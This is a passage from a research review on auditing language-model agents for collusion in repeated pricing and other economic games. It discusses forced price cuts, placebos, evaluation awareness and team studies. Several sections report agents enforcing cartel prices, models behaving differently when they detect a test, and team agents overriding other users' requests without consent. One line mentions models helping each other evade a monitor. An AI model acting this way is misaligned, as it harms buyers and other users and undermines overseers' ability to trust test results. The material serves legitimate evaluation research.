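B's price in the last row is 0.18 lower in the copy, the same as A's cut, so the response is 1. A gains 0.039 in the period of the cut and loses 0.098 in the next. The cut leaves A worse off overall, so B's response, whatever rule or motive produced it, enforces the high price.

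### Ruling out other explanations

A rival that only maximises its current profit also responds to a price cut. B's most profitable price for that period would be about 1.62 with A at 1.81, and about 1.54 with A at 1.63. Such a firm would therefore charge 0.08 less in the copy without intending to punish A, a response of 0.43. This baseline depends on the prices and the size of the cut, and it ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 across the markets that Tran and Yu tested in this way. A response counts as punishment only if it is clearly above the baseline.

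The cheating agent's profit is a weaker test. In the example, a response of 0.43 would already cancel A's gain, so an unprofitable cut doesn't prove that B is doing more than pursuing its current profit.

The audit also uses placebos, which are agents with no reason to collude, such as a model told that only the current period counts. Qwen3-32B's response to cuts was 0.51, and its placebo version's was 0.48. Because the placebo followed its rival almost as closely, the prospect of later periods doesn't explain the model's response, even though it looks like punishment.

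Researchers also ran a placebo test in a second market, where traders with private information about an asset choose how much to buy or sell, and trading less is equivalent to charging more. Q-learning programs went 86 per cent of the way from the competitive to the cartel level. The placebo programs, which ignored the future, went 124 per cent of the way, so the threat of punishment can't explain why the programs traded so little. When the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively, its rival didn't react.

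In a scale sweep, the auditor changes the units, as in an invariance test. Multiplying costs and prices by ten leaves the price index of every equilibrium unchanged, whether competitive or collusive. One trained agent always charged its cost plus 0.50, which is close to the competitive price when the cost is 1. When the cost was 10, it charged 10.50, far below the new competitive price of 14.73, and its index fell from 0.06 to −0.94.

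Positive controls are agents known to punish deviations, so they should fail the audit. Qwen3-8B, told to hold the monopoly price and answer any price cut by charging the competitive price for a period, responded by 1.72. Q-learning programs in the pricing game responded by 1.30. The Q-learning programs also cut their prices about as sharply after a rival raised its price, so they punish any departure from the usual prices, not just undercutting.

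### Equal profits, different responses

Tran and Yu used the audit to study what a pricing agent learns through reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many games and becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned more than the alternatives. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, against two scripted rivals. The copying rival matched the agent's price from the previous period. The cheating rival charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10 to 25 per cent in about half of all periods, unless the agent had recently fought a costly price war against it.

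They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. These are the results of the first training run against each rival.

| | Trained against the copying rival | Trained against the cheating rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Price index** | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| **Profit, relative to competitive profit** | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| **Response to a 10% cut** | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| **Cheater's gain over nine periods, in competitive profits** | +0.39 | −0.18 |

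Both pairs charged 2.00, twice their cost, in nearly every period. An auditor who looked only at prices and profits would judge both pairs the same way, and a regression on past prices would have almost no variation to use. But in the first pair, either firm could have cut its price and kept the gain.

The difference comes from the rival each agent trained against. The copying rival never cut its price first, so the agent learned that its own cuts were unprofitable but never had to respond to a cut that its rival started. The cheating rival returned to the monopoly price after each cut, so an agent that copied the cut one period later became the cheaper firm and won customers. It learned to exploit the cheater this way, and the same habit punished price cuts when the agent played a copy of itself.

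When the researchers put one agent of each kind in the same market, the audit showed that the cheater-trained agent was enforcing the price. It matched the other agent's price cut, which made that cut unprofitable. The other agent ignored the cheater-trained agent's cut, so that cut was profitable.

Training against the cheating rival produced enforcement in four of nine runs that differed only in their random seed. This is a very imprecise estimate, with a 95 per cent interval from 14 to 79 per cent. In seven of the runs, the pair settled on prices of about twice their cost and matched a 10 per cent cut in full. The cut lost money in four of these seven, though only narrowly in two. In the other three, the copies took turns charging the lower price, so the cheater was the cheaper firm every other period and profited from the cut. The remaining two pairs drove each other's prices down to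 cost or below. None of the three Qwen3-0.6B runs against the copying rival produced enforcement.

Even where enforcement worked, it deterred only large price cuts. At a price of 2.00, a player that cuts its price by 10 per cent gains 0.395 of a period's competitive profit, then loses 0.434 in the next period if its rival copies the cut. Cuts of up to 5 per cent were generally profitable even though the rival matched them, while cuts of 20 per cent lost money. The behaviour also depended partly on the currency. When prices were ten times as large, one of the four enforcing pairs stayed at its high price, another mostly did, and the other two fell well below the competitive level.

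None of the nine agents learned the price war that would have stopped the rival from cheating. They tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a price cut. When the researchers replaced one response in ten with a price war during training, the agent learned it in all four runs, but in three of them it used price wars mainly in situations like those it had trained in. One pair started a price war after a 20 per cent cut in period 3 but only followed the same cut in period 51. Its training games had lasted 16 periods, and the prompt showed the period number. An auditor who tested only late in the game, after prices had settled, would have missed this pair's price wars, so auditors should force cuts early and late, in several sizes and from several starting prices.

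### Agents that only have a prompt

Tran and Yu also audited nine language models that set prices from a prompt, without training in the game. GPT-5.2, run with Fish and colleagues' first prompt and a high reasoning setting, was the only one that punished price cuts. It matched a 10 per cent cut with a response of 1.01, against a baseline of 0.37. The response is still above 0.77 when each of its eight sessions is treated as a single observation.

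Only two of Tran and Yu's eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices, with indices of 0.75 and 0.88. Another settled at 2.4, where the firms earned 0.61 times the competitive profit. The average price index of 1.23 would suggest a complete cartel, but the average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level, which was not significantly above it. Fish and colleagues report that their findings of high prices and profits still hold with GPT-5.2. The results may differ partly because Tran and Yu stopped after 100 periods, when prices in two sessions were still falling.

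In one of the cartel-like sessions, both firms charged 1.81, and one agent wrote in its notes that it aimed to preserve that price. The researchers rebuilt this market with the same history and notes, but changed one sentence in the prompt to make current profit the goal. The agent's response to a price cut fell from about 1 to 0.40, roughly the baseline for that price. The change stopped the punishment even though the agent still had its written plan.

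The other models' written statements were a poor guide to their behaviour. Price wars or retaliation came up in 46 per cent of GPT-5.2's replies and in up to 16 per cent of those from the open-weight models, none of which retaliated.

### What the test can miss

The trained models had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and the only frontier models the researchers tested were OpenAI's. In their pricing game, two firms each sell one product and demand never changes. Real sellers face changing costs, more competitors and customers who return. The results show that agents can earn equal profits with different strategies, but we can't use these results to estimate how often deployed pricing agents collude.

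The comparison between the two copies also works less well through a commercial interface. With no forced cut, the rivals in both versions should make identical choices. They did so in 94 to 98 per cent of calls on the researchers' own servers, but in only 23 to 45 per cent of calls through OpenAI's interface, which doesn't reliably reproduce a model's random draws. The mismatch adds noise but doesn't bias the result, so the auditor needs more forced cuts to reach the same precision.

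That noise matters most for GPT-5.2. Across all eight sessions, a 10 per cent cut changed the cheater's profit by −0.49 competitive profits, but the margin of error was 0.62, so the verdict depends on the size of the rival's response. The researchers also chose the two cartel-like sessions for further tests after seeing their prices, and forced only six cuts in each. The results are fairly strong evidence that GPT-5.2 matches cuts, but thin evidence that it sustains cartels.

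A price cut that lasts one period can miss an agent that punishes only repeated cheating. The auditor also needs a market that can be copied. If the agent is already in use, the auditor has to build a replica of its market or use a less precise method, forcing price cuts in some real markets and comparing them with similar markets without forced cuts.

### The same test in other repeated games

An auditor can use the method in any repeated game that software can copy, as long as it is clear how a player that doesn't punish would respond. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the auditor could wait until two models have cooperated for four rounds, copy the game and replace one model's fifth move with a defection. The auditor could then compare the partner's sixth move in the two versions to see whether it retaliates.

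A player that cares only about its current payoff defects whatever its partner did, so the baseline response is zero. With the usual payoffs, the forced defection earns the first player 5 instead of 3. If that player then goes back to cooperating and its partner defects once in return, it gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round and ends up 1 point worse off. Round six is the cleanest comparison, because from round seven onward each model is also reacting to the other's reaction. The next moves of the model whose move the auditor replaced also show how it plays after exploiting a cooperator.

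The other checks also apply here. The placebo would be a model told that only the current round counts, the scale sweep would multiply all payoffs by ten, and the positive control would be a scripted tit-for-tat player. If the prompt announces the number of rounds, the auditor should force defections well before the end, because a player has less to gain from punishing when few rounds are left.

Punishment would be easier to recognise in markets where firms choose quantities rather than prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), agents that sold several products divided the markets between them. An auditor could force one agent to sell more of the product its rival had specialised in. The extra supply would lower that product's price, so a rival maximising its current profit would normally sell less of it. A rival that instead sold more, or moved into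 the first agent's market, would give up current profit, which is much harder to explain without punishment than a matched price cut.

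## Whether play in games predicts conduct in deployment

A firm buying an agent wants to know how it will treat the firm's suppliers, but a model that answers a defection with a defection has only shown what it does in that game. Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score forecasts conduct outside the test. An auditor who claims it for a game assumes that the model is not reciting a known result about a famous game or playing differently because it has detected a test. The auditor also assumes that the model treats worthless points as it would treat a real contract. Finally, the model's tendencies must persist despite the different instructions, tools and colleagues it will have in a product, as well as the changes in wording and model version that already shift scores within games.

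Psychologists face a similar problem when they give a test to a new population. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that nobody knows what a language model's score on a test built for people means until someone validates the test on models. A personality questionnaire works for people because their answers correlate in known ways and their total scores predict behaviour, but neither is guaranteed for a model. They cite Jung and colleagues, who found that models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality did not correspond to what the models did in later tasks.

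This objection applies somewhat less to games, because they record choices instead of self-descriptions and an auditor doesn't have to claim that the model has the human trait. But the auditor still has to show that the choices predict the model's conduct in deployment.

### Recognising a famous game

The prisoner's dilemma, its usual payoffs and its textbook solution are common in the text that models learn from. A model could therefore play by recalling what people have written about the game, and an auditor would learn little about how it handles a negotiation that nobody has written about. Researchers can check for recall by disguising the game.

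In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open models play copies of themselves for 50 rounds, asking only for a move each round. They then altered the prompt in steps, first presenting the game as an unnamed task, then rescaling the payoffs, and finally replacing the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". The table gives cooperation rates in per cent.

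| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Named game** | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **No name, same payoffs** | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **No name, rescaled payoffs** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| **Circle and Square as well** | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The labels accounted for nearly all of the difference in how the three larger models played, and the name of the game had no effect. These models seem to have been responding more to a word with a pleasant everyday meaning than to a game they knew. The idea that models recognize the game fits the small model better, since it almost always defected when the game was named but only about half the time when it wasn't.

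Rates between 36 and 52 per cent are also what a model would produce by choosing more or less at random, and each rate in the lower rows rests on only three to five sampled runs, so the disguise did not necessarily reveal a truer disposition. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 new games with neutral labels, six of them social dilemmas. In those six, the three larger models cooperated between 0 and 39 per cent of the time, and Qwen2.5 72B never went above 1 per cent. The payoffs differed from those in the original game, so this isn't a clean comparison, but nobody would have predicted such low cooperation from the 100 per cent rate alone. FAIRGAME and Affonso's audit already avoid the loaded words.

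Another method is to change the payoffs so that the remembered answer earns fewer points. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with 12 open models, using an ultimatum game with 100 points to divide. In the ordinary game, people often reject offers below about a third of the total. In the altered version, a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points instead of nothing. A responder trying to maximize its points should therefore reject anything under 40, while one that copies the human pattern would still accept 33 or 37. Every model received the same fixed offers, from 10 to 50 points.

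Only R1-Distill, the one model trained to reason, set its threshold at 40. Qwen3 32B rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which Bin Tareaf considers the clearest case of a memorised boundary. That interpretation is uncertain, because the same model had no threshold in the ordinary game, where a memory of human behaviour should be most apparent. The other ten models failed in ways that look even less like memory. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when it would have received 40 by refusing. Two models moved their thresholds part of the way to 40, and two moved them in the wrong direction.

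The repeated prisoner's dilemma gave better evidence that some models were following a remembered script. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was the better move whatever the partner did. Three of ten models still defected in the last round, as a textbook player would in the ordinary game.

These models are all small or old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer model may recognize a game despite a disguise that worked on Llama 3. An auditor can check for this by running a disguised version and an altered version alongside each famous game, and by asking the model in a separate session which experiment the instructions come from. Bin Tareaf's software includes such a question.

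### Noticing the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A prompt that addresses the model as Player 1 and prints a payoff table doesn't look much like office work, so models may almost always recognize standard games as tests. If they do, comparing one game with another won't reveal how awareness affects play. The direction of the effect is also hard to guess, since a model might cooperate more to look good, or defect because it treats the game as an exam question with a right answer.

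The personas in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) often noticed that they were in an evaluation. A sceptical one called the questions a "lightning round" and asked whether the evaluator was "cataloging my ethical framework". Its description made it wary of exploitation, which suggests that awareness may vary with the persona and not just with the underlying model. Alternatively, the other personas may have been just as aware but, being less suspicious, not mentioned it. Each persona answered its questions once, in a single long session, and became more suspicious as the conversation went on, so these are anecdotes more than measurements. The paper also cites earlier findings that models can distinguish evaluations from deployment, and that recognising a personality test can make their answers more socially desirable.

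None of this concerns economic games. A search of preprints in early December 2026 found no experiment that varied whether a model playing such a game believed it was being tested, though a single search could have missed one.

Such an experiment would not be hard to run. An auditor could present the forecast-sharing dilemma to a model first as a payoff table and then as a supplier's email with a spreadsheet attached, adding a line that says either that the exchange is part of a research study or that it will place a live order. But a line insisting the order is real may itself make the model suspicious, so the auditor would have to measure whether the model believes it is being tested, for example by asking a copy with the same history how likely it thinks a test is. If cooperation differed between versions but the reported likelihood did not, the wording would explain the difference better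 than awareness of being tested.

### Choices with consequences

Experimental economists tie subjects' pay to their results so that people choose as they would when something is at stake. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) lists such rules but doubts that they apply to language models, arguing that a model samples text from a learned distribution and does not make a subjective decision.

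Experiments can, however, give a model's choices consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as 40 or 80 temperature conversions. They preferred the shorter version more strongly when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, they chose which of two questions to answer. Questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the asker scored 310 points lower on a chess-style rating, which implies that, other things being equal, a model would pick such a question about 14 per cent of the time.

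Wang and colleagues call the design incentive-compatible, meaning that a chooser does best by picking what it prefers. For long professional tasks, they cut the model off after 300 tokens to save money. The model wasn't told this before it chose, so the cut-off couldn't have affected its choice. A behavioural audit can leave open whether sorting a long list is bad for a model in any deeper sense, as long as the model reliably avoids the long list.

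The experiments do not measure cooperation because no other party gains or loses from the model's choice. An auditor could add a second agent who does. Suppose two agents each have 20 lists to sort, and each may pass ten of them to the other. Every list passed on creates two lists' worth of work for the recipient, who has to redo the preparation. The table shows each agent's final workload, measured in lists, with the row agent's first.

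| | Other keeps its lists | Other passes ten |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | 20, 20 | 40, 10 |
| **Pass ten** | 10, 40 | 30, 30 |

Passing saves an agent ten lists whatever the other does, but if both pass, each does 30 lists instead of 20. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are real work that the agents would then have to do. The auditor should first check that the model picks 20 lists over 30 when it has no partner, because a model that doesn't prefer the shorter job has no incentive to pass.

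### Forty-one models on a science project

The most substantial evidence that game scores predict anything outside games comes from Kumar and colleagues. They had 41 open-weight models play six games, in two groups of five players, and then do scientific work in teams. In each science run, four teams of two or three agents, all running on the same model, took a dataset through cleaning, modelling, evaluation and writing while sharing one budget. The 17,388 runs covered 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions. GPT-5.4 mini graded each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy (whether it contained the key findings), quality (whether it had features such as specific numbers and statistical tests) and completeness (how many of seven sections had real content).

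In the weakest-link game, each of the ten players chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own effort. If all choose 10, each earns 10. If one player drops to 3, they earn 3 and the others lose 4 each. When everyone chooses the same effort, nobody gains by changing theirs alone, so every shared effort level is a Nash equilibrium. The game therefore tests whether players trust each other to choose high effort.

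The O-Ring game takes its name from the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each player withdraws between 0 and 10 units from a pool of 200 and pays for what it takes. A player's quality is its withdrawal divided by ten, and the qualities of the five team members multiply:

team output = 1,000 × share of the pool left × product of the five qualities

If both teams reach an output of 50, the ten players split a reward of 200, or 20 each. If everyone withdraws 5, output is 1,000 × 0.75 × 0.5⁵, or about 23, and everyone loses 5. If everyone withdraws 6, output is about 54 and each player earns 20 − 6 = 14. If everyone withdraws 10, output is 500, far more than the teams need, and each player earns 10.

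Each coefficient below is the difference in an outcome, scored from 0 to 1, associated with a game score one standard deviation higher. The estimates control for the other game scores, three capability benchmarks, model size and whether the model reasons before it answers.

| Score in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weakest-link: effort** | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
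| **O-Ring: withdrawal** | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| **Collective risk: contribution** | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| **Common pool: extraction** | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| **Common pool with fines: extraction** | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| **Public goods: contribution to own group** | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

All the 95 per cent intervals exclude zero except the one for common-pool extraction and completeness.

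Only O-Ring withdrawal has the same sign for all three outcomes. Kumar and colleagues take this to mean that models which use up shared resources do worse in teams. But players in this game also contribute by withdrawing. Higher withdrawals help the team up to six units, and anything beyond that is waste. In their abstract, they attribute better reports to models that "invest in multiplicative team production". Under the game's rules, those models would withdraw more, yet in the coefficients higher withdrawal goes with worse results. High withdrawal can be read as greed only if the models that did badly mostly withdrew more than six units.

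The rest of the table gives little evidence that cooperative models make better colleagues. The weakest-link, public goods and two common-pool games have a clear cooperative direction. Across their 12 coefficients, cooperative play is associated with a better outcome in four, a worse one in seven, and no clear difference in one. None of the four better outcomes is in completeness. For example, models that put more effort into the weakest-link game write slightly more accurate reports but finish fewer of their sections.

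The common-pool coefficients are too large to take literally. An increase of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 would turn a poor report into an excellent one, and the coefficient for the version with fines is nearly the opposite. Models that extract a lot in one version probably do so in the other, and when two predictors are correlated, a regression can estimate their combined effect much better than their separate effects. A model that extracted one standard deviation more in both versions would score 0.13 higher on quality, 0.35 higher on completeness and 0.045 lower on accuracy.

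Some of the printed game prompts also give the wrong number of players. For instance, the instructions for the game with fines mention eight players, but the game had ten.

### How much 41 models can show

Each model has one score per game, so the scores vary only across the 41 models, however many science runs there are. The outcome equation as printed has no term for other consistent differences in performance between models. About 85 results from each model therefore count as separate evidence about its disposition, and the published intervals may be much too narrow.

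Under the formula for correlated decisions, a leftover correlation of 0.1 between results from the same model means the intervals should be about three times as wide (√(1 + 84 × 0.1)). All three weakest-link coefficients would then be indistinguishable from zero. The O-Ring coefficients would still differ from zero, with an interval of roughly −0.040 to −0.006 for accuracy. At a leftover correlation of 0.3, the O-Ring coefficient for accuracy would also be indistinguishable from zero, but those for quality and completeness would not. The true correlation could be higher or lower than either figure, but the O-Ring association holds up best of the set.

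Kumar and colleagues describe their results as "predictive association, not causal identification". A more capable model might do well in both the games and the science, so they control for benchmark scores and model size. Size needs particular attention because the traits that standard methods extract from large sets of benchmark scores are often proxies for parameter count, as Kearns (2025) shows in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The controls help, but the effects of six game scores and five model characteristics are hard to separate with only 41 models. Kumar and colleagues find that higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, are associated with lower quality and completeness, which they attribute to overlap between the predictors.

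For someone buying a negotiating agent, a more important limitation is that the study doesn't test whether a model that exploits partners in a game also exploits them at work. The agents in the science teams shared one goal and the graders looked at the report, so the study tests whether game scores predict good teamwork as judged by its product. The budget records could have provided evidence closer to the buyer's concern, for example by showing how much each team left for the teams that came after it.

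The games also save less time than they seem to. One sweep of all six took 1.5 minutes, against 10.4 for a science run, but a reliable profile needs about 20 sweeps, which take as long as three science runs. A firm with many possible uses for a model could reuse the profile for each of them, but a firm with one job in mind might learn more from running that job three times.

### The same models in teams

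Evidence from work-like settings gives more reason for caution. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models the same job alone and in a team of one manager and eight programmers. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. Catching 95 per cent of cases in the test set would cost at least $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to decide what to give up.

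Claude Mythos Preview favoured the patients much more when it worked alone than in a team, where its program caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the cases. That was the largest gap among the five models. The same model had the smallest gap, 3 points, when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that an operator cannot forecast what a team will do from tests of a single agent. Games might be a better guide than solo tests because they involve other players, but the study had no game scores to test this.

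Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from agents leaving problems for other agents to handle. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice the missed cases, and to fix what they noticed. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 percentage points to 4 on average across the models. This may somewhat overstate how much of the gap the behaviours explain, because the model that labelled them had access to each run's outcome. The same behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task.

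Most standard games can't detect this kind of failure, because every player is prompted for a move each round and so can't harm the group by failing to look. The game Shi and colleagues used, in which somebody has to volunteer, comes closer to detecting it.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that act for different people, which is closer to the buyer and seller in an economic game. It compared one coordinator serving everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent, across 77 scenarios and up to five models. In one setting, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 64 per cent for a coordinator. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82 per cent in teams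 of four to 25 per cent in teams of sixteen.

Anthropic's frontier models cooperated more than OpenAI's in the games of Affonso's audit, and a similar difference appeared when agents shared a computing budget. Opus 5 never stopped or shrank another user's job without consent, while the GPT and Qwen agents did so 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. A Claude model judged whether users had consented, and nobody checked its verdicts against human ones, so this difference may be smaller than it looks. It disappeared when the agents handled group orders and bookings. They overrode another user's request at least once in 72 per cent of runs with Opus 5 and 74 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 65 and 77 per cent for the two GPT models. If restraint over a computing budget doesn't carry over to a shared food order, there is less reason to expect a matrix game score to predict conduct in deployment.

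The surrounding software and instructions often mattered more than the model. In the bookings, one user's agent nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but the message reached that agent's prompt before it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs. An auditor could easily mistake the missed requests for disregard of others. When the researchers reran failed bookings with Opus 5, 46 per cent honoured the request without any change, and 73 per cent did so when the platform blocked orders until the agent had read its messages. In a clinic where agents competed for appointments, adding three instructions raised Opus 5's success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, well above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent.

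Group results can also differ when individual behaviour doesn't. Suppose nine agents each choose service A a third of the time. If they choose independently, about three of them will usually turn up there. If they all follow the same signal, either all nine will turn up or none will. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found this effect in two models. Both chose each service at nearly the same rate whether or not the agents in a group saw the same number, but the group outcomes differed markedly. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), 129 of 240 people averaged journeys of less than an hour, and no agent did. A firm that deploys a thousand copies of an agent therefore needs to know how their choices are correlated, which a cooperation rate for individual agents doesn't measure.

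### What a convincing validation study would need

When testing whether game scores predict later conduct, the sample size is the number of models, however many times each one is run. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, a study needs about 29 unrelated models, and for a correlation of 0.3 it needs about 85. Models from the same family resemble each other, so in practice a study would need more. It would help to include commercial models from several developers as well as open ones.

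The study also has to predict conduct, as recorded in logs, separately from success at the task, because agents that behave worse can score higher. In Paliskara and colleagues' shared-budget setting, runs in which agents interfered with each other's jobs usually scored higher. Interference without consent would be a good outcome to predict, because it varied widely between models and a program can count most of it. The researchers should measure it in at least two settings, since one setting alone would have made the Claude models look uniformly considerate.

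The researchers would then publish their predictions before running the work tasks, and fit the method on some model families and test it on others. They should include disguised and altered versions of the games, and check whether each model thought it was being tested. In one arm of the study, the games and the work should use the same standing instructions and tools. If game scores predicted conduct only in that arm, a buyer would have to audit the finished product rather than rely on results for the bare model.

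Finally, game scores would have to predict conduct in deployment better than predictors that are easier to obtain or more direct, such as the developer's name, general benchmarks and a few trial runs of the job itself. Trial runs are the hardest to beat, and a study that left them out could report a strong correlation even if buyers could predict conduct just as well without the games.

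## When cooperation is the wrong target

Even if a game score predicted an agent's conduct perfectly, someone would still have to decide what conduct is desirable. A higher cooperation rate is not always better. Suppose two sellers' agents each choose a high or a low price for similar products, with these payoffs.

| | Seller A | Seller B | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both price high** | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
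| **A low, B high** | 8 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| **A high, B low** | 0 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| **Both price low** | 2 | 2 | 12 | 16 |

For the sellers, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller earns 2 more by pricing low, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both price high. "Cooperating" means pricing high, and the total is the lowest in the table when both sellers do it. If both switched to low prices, the sellers would together lose 8 and the buyers would gain 12, so the buyers could fully compensate the sellers and still be 4 better off.

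The same seller payoffs could also apply to two firms that exchange honest or padded forecasts, where cooperation hurts no one else. An auditor who records only the players' payoffs can't tell these cases apart. In Affonso's audit, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated conditionally, returning cooperation and answering defection with defection. A supplier might welcome that behavior, but a seller who played the same way would be enforcing a high price. Two models that helped each other evade a monitor would also have a high cooperation rate.

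### Four standards for one price cut

An auditor could judge the sellers' agents by the principal's interest, the players' joint payoff, the welfare of everyone affected, or what people think is appropriate. The payoffs determine how A's decision to price low instead of high rates under the first three standards.

| | A's principal | Both sellers together | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B prices high** | +2 | −4 | +6 |
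| **B prices low** | +2 | −4 | −2 |

A's principal gains in a single round when A cuts its price, though it may lose in a repeated game if B retaliates. The sellers' joint payoff always falls. The effect on the combined payoff of sellers and buyers depends on whether B's price is already low, because buyers gain 10 from the first low price and only 2 from the second. Adding up the payoffs treats a point of profit as equal to a point of savings for buyers. Someone who cared mainly about buyers would favour the cut whatever B charges, so an auditor who uses the combined payoff has to state how much weight each group gets.

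Payoffs can't show what people consider appropriate, so the auditor has to ask people directly. In a dictator game over £10, a principal earns the most if its agent gives nothing away, and the joint payoff is £10 however the agent splits it. Only people's views about fairness favour an equal split.

Different jobs may call for different standards. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the prices set by consumer-facing agents with competitive prices, testing agents in positions of trust with variants of the trust game, and checking whether agents that allocate benefits treat applicants equally. The auditor should choose the standard before the games begin, because almost any pattern of play looks good by some standard.

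### What people expect from a model that acts for someone

In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) measured this fourth standard in samples chosen to represent the British and American populations. They paid participants a bonus for guessing how most others would rate an action, which encourages people to report a shared norm instead of a private opinion. Ratings ran from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

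In the British experiment, 1,153 people rated every whole-pound split of £10 in a dictator game. Half of them read that a person had chosen the split, and half that the person had delegated the choice to a language model. Both groups rated an equal split highest, but the delegation group gave lower ratings for every gift from £0 to £7. The gap was largest at £4 (0.21) and almost as large at the equal split (0.20). Stinginess can't explain the gap at the equal split, so part of the effect may be dislike of delegating the decision at all.

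In the American experiment, 1,505 participants rated how appropriate it was to reject an offer in an ultimatum game. They rated rejection as more appropriate when a model made the offer than when a person did, but only if the offer gave the responder more than half. The abstract leaves out this condition. Whether a model or a person did the rejecting made no detectable difference to the ratings.

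Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people want models to be neither ungenerous nor too generous with their principal's money. The evidence against too much generosity is weaker than the evidence against too little, because it comes from ratings of the rejection rather than the offer. In the dictator game, people rated gifts of £8 to £10 about the same whether a model or a person made them. People's actual behaviour may also differ from their ratings. They cite Borthakur and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to reject low offers from an AI than from a person, and less likely to reject high ones.

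In a dictator game, a model that splits the money equally comes closest to what people expect, even though this costs its principal half the sum. This result didn't change, and it is the most useful one for an audit.

### Training an agent to be loyal

Other researchers train models directly on the principal's interest. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines loyalty as control over information. A loyal agent doesn't reveal facts that the other side can exploit, and doesn't let manipulative messages change its decisions. The paper's benchmark has 10,298 examples, including bargaining, complaints and financial advice.

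To measure leakage, they give the agent's reply to a second model that hasn't seen the principal's private information and ask it to work out the private facts. A third model compares these guesses with the truth. The training reward is

reward = task progress − 0.5 × leakage

with both terms between 0 and 1. The agent learns from this reward by reinforcement learning. For manipulation, the reward depends on choosing the option that the genuine evidence supports and on citing that evidence. All figures in the table are percentages, with arrows showing the change from before to after training.

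| | Leakage | Task progress | Correct decisions under manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | 58 → 19 | 52 → 60 | 54 → 66 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 37 → 6 | 58 → 63 | 59 → 71 |
| **Marin 8B** | 57 → 13 | 51 → 62 | 52 → 80 |
| **GPT-5.5, no loyalty training** | 19 | 65 | 84 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8, no loyalty training** | 11 | 66 | 88 |

The small models leaked less without becoming less useful. Instructions to reason about loyalty worked less reliably, halving Llama's leakage but leaving Marin's unchanged. On another team's benchmark, the trained Qwen model harmed its principal less often, with the rate falling from 41.7 to 12.0 per cent, but its leakage rate fell only from 12.0 to 10.2 per cent. The large fall in leakage may therefore be partly specific to the training benchmark. Huang and colleagues also score leakage one reply at a time, which could miss an agent that reveals a budget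 gradually, as Alavi and Nozari's headphone buyer did.

The researchers' ethics statement puts truthfulness, the law and the welfare of third parties before loyalty, but the reward has no term for any of these. They checked samples of 500 replies per model and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1 per cent, with similar rates before and after training. They did not measure how the agents' behaviour affected anyone other than the principal. In the seller example, an agent that kept its principal's costs secret, resisted every trick and priced high would be perfectly loyal while buyers got nothing.

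### Effects on people who don't use AI

Agents can also affect people who never deal with them. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026), people in Germany played a public goods game once, in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens, and every token contributed paid 0.4 to each member of the group. The study compared two sets of about 80 people who were not allowed to use AI. One set knew the ban covered their whole group, and the other knew some members might be exempt.

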